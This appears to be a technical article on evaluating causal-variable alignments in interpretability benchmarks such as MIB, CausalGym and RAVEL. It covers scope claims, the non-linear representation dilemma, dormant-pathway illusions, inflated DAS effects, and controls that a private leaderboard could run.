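Each of five tasks was changed in two ways, with changes such as typos, names from another language, a new currency and new symbols for multiple-choice options. The score was the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so chance is 0.5. Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 changes. It scored 0.86 with the new currency and 0.997 with the foreign names, compared with 0.63 and 0.77 for the network's confidence in its own answers. Classifiers trained on the part of the activation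 vector outside the variable's directions scored only 0.56 and 0.54.

The method needs a good causal model. On ordinary questions from MMLU, an exam that covers many subjects, confidence did slightly better than the method (0.81 against 0.79). Huang, Tao and colleagues suggest that the questions share little beyond their multiple-choice format, so the causal model leaves out most of what answering them involves.

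Features with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but this pattern didn't hold when IIA was close to 100%. Some features in early layers had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the network computes them easily even when its final answer is wrong. Testing how well features predict correctness could therefore help researchers choose between two alignments with the same IIA.

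A successful prediction doesn't show that the whole explanation applies to the new inputs, because the method always uses them as counterfactual inputs. In the relabeling test, digit-labeled questions used this way gave the predicted answer 92–96% of the time, close to the network's 95% accuracy on them. But someone who had used them as base inputs would have expected the network to get many more of them wrong.

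### Wrong, or right for fewer inputs?

The failure with digits has two possible interpretations. One is that the causal model is wrong, because it implies that the type of label makes no difference and the experiment showed that it does. The other is that the network answers lettered and numbered questions differently, and the causal model is right about the lettered ones. The scores fit both interpretations, so the disagreement is partly about what the researchers originally claimed.

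In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim should go no further than the causal evidence for it. If changing some activations makes a language model refuse harmful requests, this shows only that the change causes refusals under the tested conditions. Those activations may not be the refusal mechanism, and the change may not work against a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the refusal).

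They ask researchers to specify the quantity they estimate, the interventions they allow, and the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. For the color questions, the quantity is IIA and the allowed interventions are swaps of 16 directions between lettered questions. Before anyone tried digits, "the network uses this position variable" and "the network uses it when the labels are letters" were both in that set.

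Li, Tan and colleagues (*Bucketing the Good Apples*, 2026) developed a way to find the inputs for which an alignment works. They link two inputs if swapping in either direction gives the predicted output, then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. They then train a classifier to predict whether an unseen input belongs to the group. The classifier is essential because the group was chosen for successful swaps, so its IIA on the original inputs is high by construction.

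They applied this to Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which read lists of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions about them. The causal model had one variable for the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of pairs were linked, but the alignment worked well for the first three positions and the last one. A classifier that used only the position picked out a group with an IIA of 90%, and one that used sparse autoencoder features reached 98%. A narrower claim is reasonable here because the position is known before a swap, and swaps between the first and last statements still change the answer.

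Narrowing a claim to the cases where the alignment works can also leave it with almost no content. Li and colleagues fitted MDAS features for the language of *RAVEL* cities in Llama-3.1 8B and got a held-out IIA of 14.3%. The alignment worked about 98% of the time within groups of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. But swapping the language feature between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change the output, so a swap with no effect would also pass. The alignment mostly failed on pairs with different languages, which are the ones that could support the claim.

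A failure may also mean that the causal model lacks a variable. Li and colleagues trained a small network to compute "(A and B) or C", and found features that matched the final answer on 78% of swaps. The features worked mainly when "A and B" was false, so that the answer was C. When the researchers added a variable for "A and B" and repeated the search, they could locate both parts separately. Similarly, the digit result might lead to a better causal model with two routes to the answer.

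Successful transfer is easier to interpret than failed transfer. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) uses transfer between types of input to check DAS, on the grounds that directions that merely fit their training pairs would not be expected to transfer. A failure could mean that the causal model is wrong, that it lacks a variable, or that it is correct but applies to a narrower range of inputs.

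### Fixing the scope in advance

Researchers can avoid some of this dispute by deciding which inputs a claim covers before they see the scores. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, tested whether an operation learned from one set of symbols would work on another. Shan asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the number before 3 and the number after 3, and subtracted one activation vector from the other. Shan then added the difference to a run that asked for the letter after "i". If the difference represented "previous instead of next", the output should have moved from "j" towards "h".

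Shan tested 36 candidate transfers, one for each combination of two prompt wordings, three pairs of symbol sets and six ordered pairs of operations. Before opening the confirmation data, Shan fixed the candidates, the controls, the rule for choosing layers and a significance test that corrected for all 36. Five candidates passed on the first dataset and three on the second, but only one passed on both. Shan therefore claims transfer only for that wording, pair of symbol sets and pair of operations, in one network. Without the fixed list, a paper could easily have presented the same result as evidence for a general "previous" operation.

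MIB's organisers could attach a similar statement of scope to each causal variable. For answer position, the scope could be any four-option question with single-character labels. Results on digit labels would then count toward the ranking, and the features from the relabeling test would lose points. The organisers could instead limit the scope to capital letters and report digits separately, outside the ranking. Either choice is fair if they make it before they see any submissions. They would also need to report the scores for no swap and for whole-state patching with each type of label, since a score of 49% is hard to interpret without knowing that no swap scores 32%.

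If teams could choose their own scope, they might restrict it to the easiest inputs. The organisers could discourage this by reporting the share of pairs each claim covers. In the list task, for example, an alignment limited to four of the ten positions would cover 16% of pairs if all positions were equally common.

The organisers could publish the scope but keep the changes secret, such as the use of digit labels in some private questions. Once developers learned of the digit labels, they could add digit-labeled questions to their training pairs, and their scores would probably rise. But as the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding shows, a good score on both kinds of question would no longer be evidence that one mechanism handles both. The organisers would then need a new change that nobody had trained on.

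## Can an alignment pass a held-out test and still misdescribe the network?

Testing on digit labels can show that an alignment works only for letters, and testing on new names can show that it has memorised the old ones. But some errors occur on every pair, so no choice of test pairs reveals them. A flexible featurizer can perform the computation it was supposed to find in the network. A swap can act through a route the network doesn't normally use, or change the output much more than the network's own activations do. To catch such errors, researchers have to change something other than the pairs, such as the network, the labels or the features they swap.

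### Matching any network to any algorithm

A featurizer must be invertible but can otherwise take any form. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that with this much freedom, almost any causal model fits almost any network perfectly.

In the addition example, suppose the featurizer turns each activation vector into two features, one for the carry and one that identifies the whole input. This is possible as long as no two inputs share an activation vector. An ordinary run on 17+25 gives "carry 1, input 17+25". Swapping in the carry from 30+47 gives "carry 0, input 17+25", a combination that no ordinary run produces. The inverse has to turn this combination into some activation vector, but nothing specifies which one. We can therefore define it to return any unused vector from which the later layers output 32, the causal model's answer. Doing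 the same for every other pair gives an IIA of 100%, whether or not the network computes a carry.

The theorem assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, and that at every layer each possible answer results from some activation vector. It also assumes that the network has room for the causal model's variables in the right order and performs the task correctly. Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for language models, and they prove that transformers with random weights almost surely keep their inputs distinct. The argument does not work for the rotations used in DAS, which are too constrained.

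The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. Gradient descent might not find it, or might find one that fails on new pairs.

### Aligning networks that have learned nothing

Sutter and colleagues therefore compared rotations with non-linear maps built from reversible neural networks. They began with the task from the first DAS experiments, in which a network judges whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation. In a network with random weights, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80%. In the trained network, rotations worked much worse at the third layer than at the first two, which could be taken as evidence about where the network stores the two comparisons. This difference between layers disappeared with the non-linear maps.

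The next experiments used indirect object identification in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The causal model had one variable for the order of the names, and the output was always one of two names, so guessing would score 50%. Non-linear maps reached 100% IIA in untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training. The IIA of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy.

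All of these scores come from test data. For the language models, the test sentences were new, but the names in them had appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues tested on different names, they could no longer align the untrained 410-million-parameter model. In the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100% and the rotation did reasonably well. (They write in their discussion that the map fails on new names, but their appendix shows this only for the untrained model.) Holding out names as well as sentences therefore catches the error in this case.

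Testing on new entities may not always expose a misdescription. In the relation task, the objects are vectors of random numbers, so practically every test object is new, yet the flexible map still scored over 80% on the random network. This may be because the answers are always "true" or "false", and both appear in the training data. In contrast, a map fitted to an untrained language model has to learn which activation vectors make that model output each name, and it can't learn this for names missing from its training data. If this explanation is right, entity splits give the best protection when the answers are new too.

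In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a network to compute "(A and B) or (B and C)" by working out each bracket first, so they knew which algorithm it used. A rival causal model gets the same answers by working out "A or C" and combining the result with B. From the second layer on, rotations had a nearly perfect IIA for the network's algorithm and about 75% for the rival. Non-linear maps scored nearly perfectly for both, so their scores could not show which algorithm the network used.

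This result favors rotations, but the researchers had trained the network to keep its variables in separate neurons, where they are easy to find with a rotation. Rotations might miss a variable that a network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible an alignment should be, which is the dilemma their title refers to.

### The non-linear entry in the shared task

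This problem could affect the non-linear featurizer from the BlackboxNLP competition, but only if its small neural network is part of the finished alignment. Arad and colleagues report that the network was active only during training. If so, the theorem doesn't apply to the uploaded featurizer. The organisers could confirm this by inspecting the files.

If the small network did stay active, the private test set might not reveal the problem. The answers to the color questions are always capital letters, as in training, and the team didn't enter indirect object identification, where both the private names and the answers are new. A more direct control would be to fit the same featurizer to a copy of Llama-3.1 with random weights and see how high its IIA gets. MIB normally discards questions that the language model gets wrong, so the organisers would have to turn off that filter.

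### A swap that opens a dormant pathway

Even a single direction can give the right outputs for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that has three hidden neurons and copies its input $x$ to its output $y$:

$$(h_1,h_2,h_3)=(x,0,x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3=x$$

The signal travels through $h_3$. The neuron $h_1$ also holds the input, but it has no effect on the output. The neuron $h_2$ could affect the output, but it is always zero.

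Let the base input be 1 and the counterfactual input 5, so that the activation vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping $h_3$ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Swapping only $h_1$ or only $h_2$ leaves the output at 1. But now consider the direction $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which combines the two. Swapping along it gives

$$(1,0,1)+\big[v\cdot(4,0,4)\big]\,v=(1,0,1)+(2,2,0)=(3,2,1),\qquad y=2\cdot2+1=5$$

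The difference between the two inputs' values of $h_1$ activates $h_2$, which Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway. The same algebra works for any two inputs, so IIA is 100% on every pair, and no held-out pair can show that the network normally relies on neither neuron.

They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. They used DAS to search an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, for a direction that encodes the position of the names. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributed little to the task. Swapping the learned direction reduced the network's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but swapping all of the MLP's hidden activations increased it by 8%.

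The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 hidden neurons to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the hidden space have no effect on the output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. Much of the effect had therefore depended on a part of the hidden activations that doesn't reach the rest of the network.

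The test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates, so memorised entities do not explain the result. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with a stronger effect.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the same removal test to $h_3$, the direction everyone accepts in the toy network. The part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this part alone changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the original effect, so the right direction fails the test.

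That figure depends on leaving the shortened vector at its new length. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling it to length 1, as the original code did, would make the loss even larger. In this network, rescaling removes the loss and brings the output back to 5. But the rescaled part of the misleading direction $v$ is exactly the same vector, so it passes too. Without rescaling, $v$ keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as $h_3$. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't identify the faithful direction in this network.

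They also consider the GPT-2 result weak, because swapping the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, while a direction in the residual stream at the same layer had an IIA of about 70%. The model's preference for one name over the other can shrink a lot without changing its answer. For instance, if the probabilities go from 50.5% and 49.5% to 50.25% and 49.75%, the preference has roughly halved but the same name still wins. Makelov and colleagues argue that the effect is still substantial for one component, since networks often spread a signal over several, and three such components together would change the answer.

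A second experiment, on facts such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, is easier to criticise because Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction would probably fail on other facts. A held-out test would reveal that failure, but it would not resolve the disagreement about the name experiment, which already included a held-out test.

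The remaining dispute is mostly about what counts as an explanation. Makelov and colleagues think an effect that relies on a normally inactive route reveals little about how the network ordinarily does the task. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases as interesting evidence of latent causal structure. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, where rotating the hidden layer lets $v$ take over the role of $h_3$. In GPT-2, the same change would mix activations from separate components, so they have a better reason to treat the two routes as different.

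IIA can't settle this, because it measures how often a swap produces the predicted answer, regardless of how the network arrives at it. A benchmark would have to specify whether an alignment should describe what the network does on ordinary inputs or what a swap can make it do.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

The direction in GPT-2's MLP had more effect than the full set of activations that contained it. *Whose Effect Is It?* shows that such inflated effects are common and explains where they come from. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the counterfactual and base activation vectors, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the vector. The output here is the log odds of the counterfactual answer over the base answer. If we treat the later layers as approximately linear, swapping along one direction $d$ has the effect $e(d)$, and swapping the whole vector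 has the effect $G$:

$$e(d)=(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta),\qquad G=w\cdot\Delta=\sum_j (w\cdot d_j)(d_j\cdot\Delta)$$

The directions $d_j$ are orthogonal and together span the whole vector. The effects of the parts therefore add up to the effect of the whole, and one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts combined move the output in the opposite direction.

For a vector with two entries, where $\Delta=(1,0)$ and $w=(1,1)$, the whole swap has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.21, and the direction at right angles to it has an effect of −0.21. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the whole swap because it changes the second entry by 0.35, although this entry is the same on both inputs. If $w$ were (0, 1) instead, the whole swap would have no effect and the halfway direction would have an effect of 0.5, as in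 a dormant pathway.

DAS tends to find such directions because its usual loss keeps rewarding a higher probability for the predicted answer, even beyond what the network itself would give. For a single pair, the largest possible effect depends on the angle $\theta$ between $w$ and $\Delta$:

$$\frac{e_{\max}}{G}=\frac12\left(1+\frac1{\cos\theta}\right)$$

The same formula holds for averages over many pairs if they share one gradient direction.

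One worked case uses Qwen2.5-0.5B and film reviews such as "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it." The prompt ends with "Conclusion: This movie is", and the output measure is the log odds between "terrible" and "great". The researchers swapped activations at the last token after the final layer. Everything that affects the next word passes through this vector, so swapping the whole vector has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire review. On 100 test pairs, swapping along the direction learned by DAS moved the log odds 2.98 times as far as swapping the whole vector. The formula predicts a maximum of 3.14, which corresponds to an angle of about 79 degrees. The rest of the vector must therefore push the output back by roughly twice the review's full effect.

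New test items don't remove the excess, because the same shift applies to all of them. At this final vector, DAS exceeded the full effect in all 13 models tested on held-out templates for indirect object identification with two names. On *RAVEL*'s test prompts, it did so in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could clearly exceed the full effect.

Changing the loss helps. The researchers retrained DAS from the same starting directions, across fourteen models and many tasks, with a loss that penalised any deviation from the full effect. The resulting effect was typically within about 3% of the full effect.

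Inflated effects also occur inside the network. At the word "cherished" in layer 10, whole-state patching produced 0.09 of the full effect and DAS produced 0.86. When the researchers prevented the swap from changing the attention patterns in later layers, the DAS effect fell to 0.09, the same as for whole-state patching. The learned direction had worked mainly by making later layers attend more to that word.

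In six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS had an effect even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, either alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the full effect.

An alignment isn't necessarily wrong because its direction has a larger effect than the whole activation containing it. Makelov and colleagues also studied a direction in GPT-2's residual stream that passed several other checks. It reduced the preference for the right name by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream. The larger reduction doesn't add to or outweigh the evidence from those checks.

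### CausalGym with whole-state patching as the reference

*CausalGym* ranks methods by the size of their effects, so inflated effects can change the ranking. For each model size, the median ratio of DAS's score to that of whole-state patching was between 2.1 and 3.1. One possible explanation is that DAS found better places to intervene.

*Whose Effect Is It?* tests this by rebuilding the benchmark's maps for six models and comparing the two interventions at the sites where DAS did best. In each model, DAS's excess effect at those sites was 1.02 to 1.08 times the total gap in scores. DAS therefore led because it produced larger effects at the same sites, and its choice of sites added nothing. Correcting the benchmark's mixed-up token positions raised linear probes to about the level of whole-state patching on the affected tasks, but DAS still scored higher.

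*CausalGym*'s control, which replaces the right answers with unrelated words, supports the same conclusion. Once each method's effect on this control was subtracted, DAS beat whole-state patching on the median task only in the two smallest of the nine models.

Some of the benchmark's findings hold up. *CausalGym* traced how a word such as "No" allows "ever" later in a sentence, and in the rebuilt map that path follows the sites where whole-state patching has its largest effects. DAS also has an effect at the first word in later layers, but whole-state patching has almost none there, so this part of the map is much weaker evidence about the network.

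### What accuracy can hide

*RAVEL* and most MIB tasks count correct outputs instead of measuring effect sizes. Suppose the base answer leads the counterfactual answer by 2 in log odds. If patching the whole state shifts the log odds toward the counterfactual answer by 3 and patching a learned direction shifts them by 9, both outputs count as correct, and accuracy doesn't reflect the difference. At a weaker site, the shifts might be 1 and 3. Only the learned direction would then produce the counterfactual answer, so its inflated effect would give it higher accuracy than whole-state patching.

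In the experiments, DAS exceeded the full effect after the final layer in 1,103 cases. DAS had significantly higher accuracy than whole-state patching in 555 of these. In another 317, both had perfect accuracy, so accuracy didn't reveal DAS's larger effect. We likewise can't tell from the perfect scores for MIB's answer letter in Llama-3.1 whether DAS has an inflated effect.

Whole-state patching is a suitable reference only when swapping the whole state should also give the predicted answer. It should not for 17+25 and 30+47, where a good alignment for the carry ought to beat whole-state patching, or for *RAVEL* pairs on which the answer should stay unchanged. A benchmark should therefore compare alignments with whole-state patching only on suitable pairs, such as *RAVEL* questions about the target attribute, rather than on overall scores.

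### Which controls could a private leaderboard run?

The files that teams upload to MIB are enough for some controls, but others require fitting the method again.

| Control | Error it can expose | Possible with an uploaded alignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the method to an untrained network | The featurizer computes the variable itself | No, it needs the training code |
| Fit the method to arbitrary answers | The search can produce almost any output | No, it needs the training code |
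| Limit the featurizer's capacity | The featurizer is flexible enough to fit any algorithm | Yes |
| Compare with whole-state patching | The effect is inflated, or uses some dormant pathways | Yes, on suitable pairs |
| Fit the method to a network with a known circuit | The method finds variables that the network doesn't use | No, it needs a new alignment |

Running an uploaded alignment on an untrained network would be pointless. Its directions were fitted to the trained network, so it would fail even if the method could align the untrained one perfectly. The organisers would need the training code and enough computing power to repeat the search on the untrained network. Because a low score on this control makes a method look better, they could then also keep the arbitrary answers secret so that nobody could tune a method to do badly on them.

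A capacity limit is easy to enforce. The organisers can count the featurizer's parameters and test whether it is linear by checking that the features of a sum of two vectors equal the sum of their features. They could rank linear and non-linear featurizers separately instead of banning the non-linear ones, since some variables may need them. But a limit does not prevent problems from dormant pathways or inflated effects, because both can occur with a single direction.

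Whole-state patching is the most practical addition. MIB already reports it as a baseline, and *Whose Effect Is It?* estimates that its full check takes at most five patched runs per test pair and no training. The organisers would have to record log odds as well as hits. They could then report the learned effect next to the whole-state effect, and repeat the learned swap with attention frozen. These checks would have flagged the MLP direction in GPT-2, but they would miss the dormant pathway in the toy network, where the misleading direction and the whole vector have exactly the same effect.

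Networks with known circuits allow a more direct test, because the organisers know the right explanation. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers trained to implement particular circuits. MIB has one network of this kind in its circuit track but none in its causal variable track. The organisers could add pairs of networks that give the same answers through different algorithms, as in the experiment by Sutter and colleagues, and keep secret which network uses which algorithm. Teams would fit both causal models to each network, and a method would pass only if it gave the correct causal model a clearly higher IIA. Language models may store their variables much less neatly than these small networks, so a pass would still be limited evidence about an alignment in Llama.
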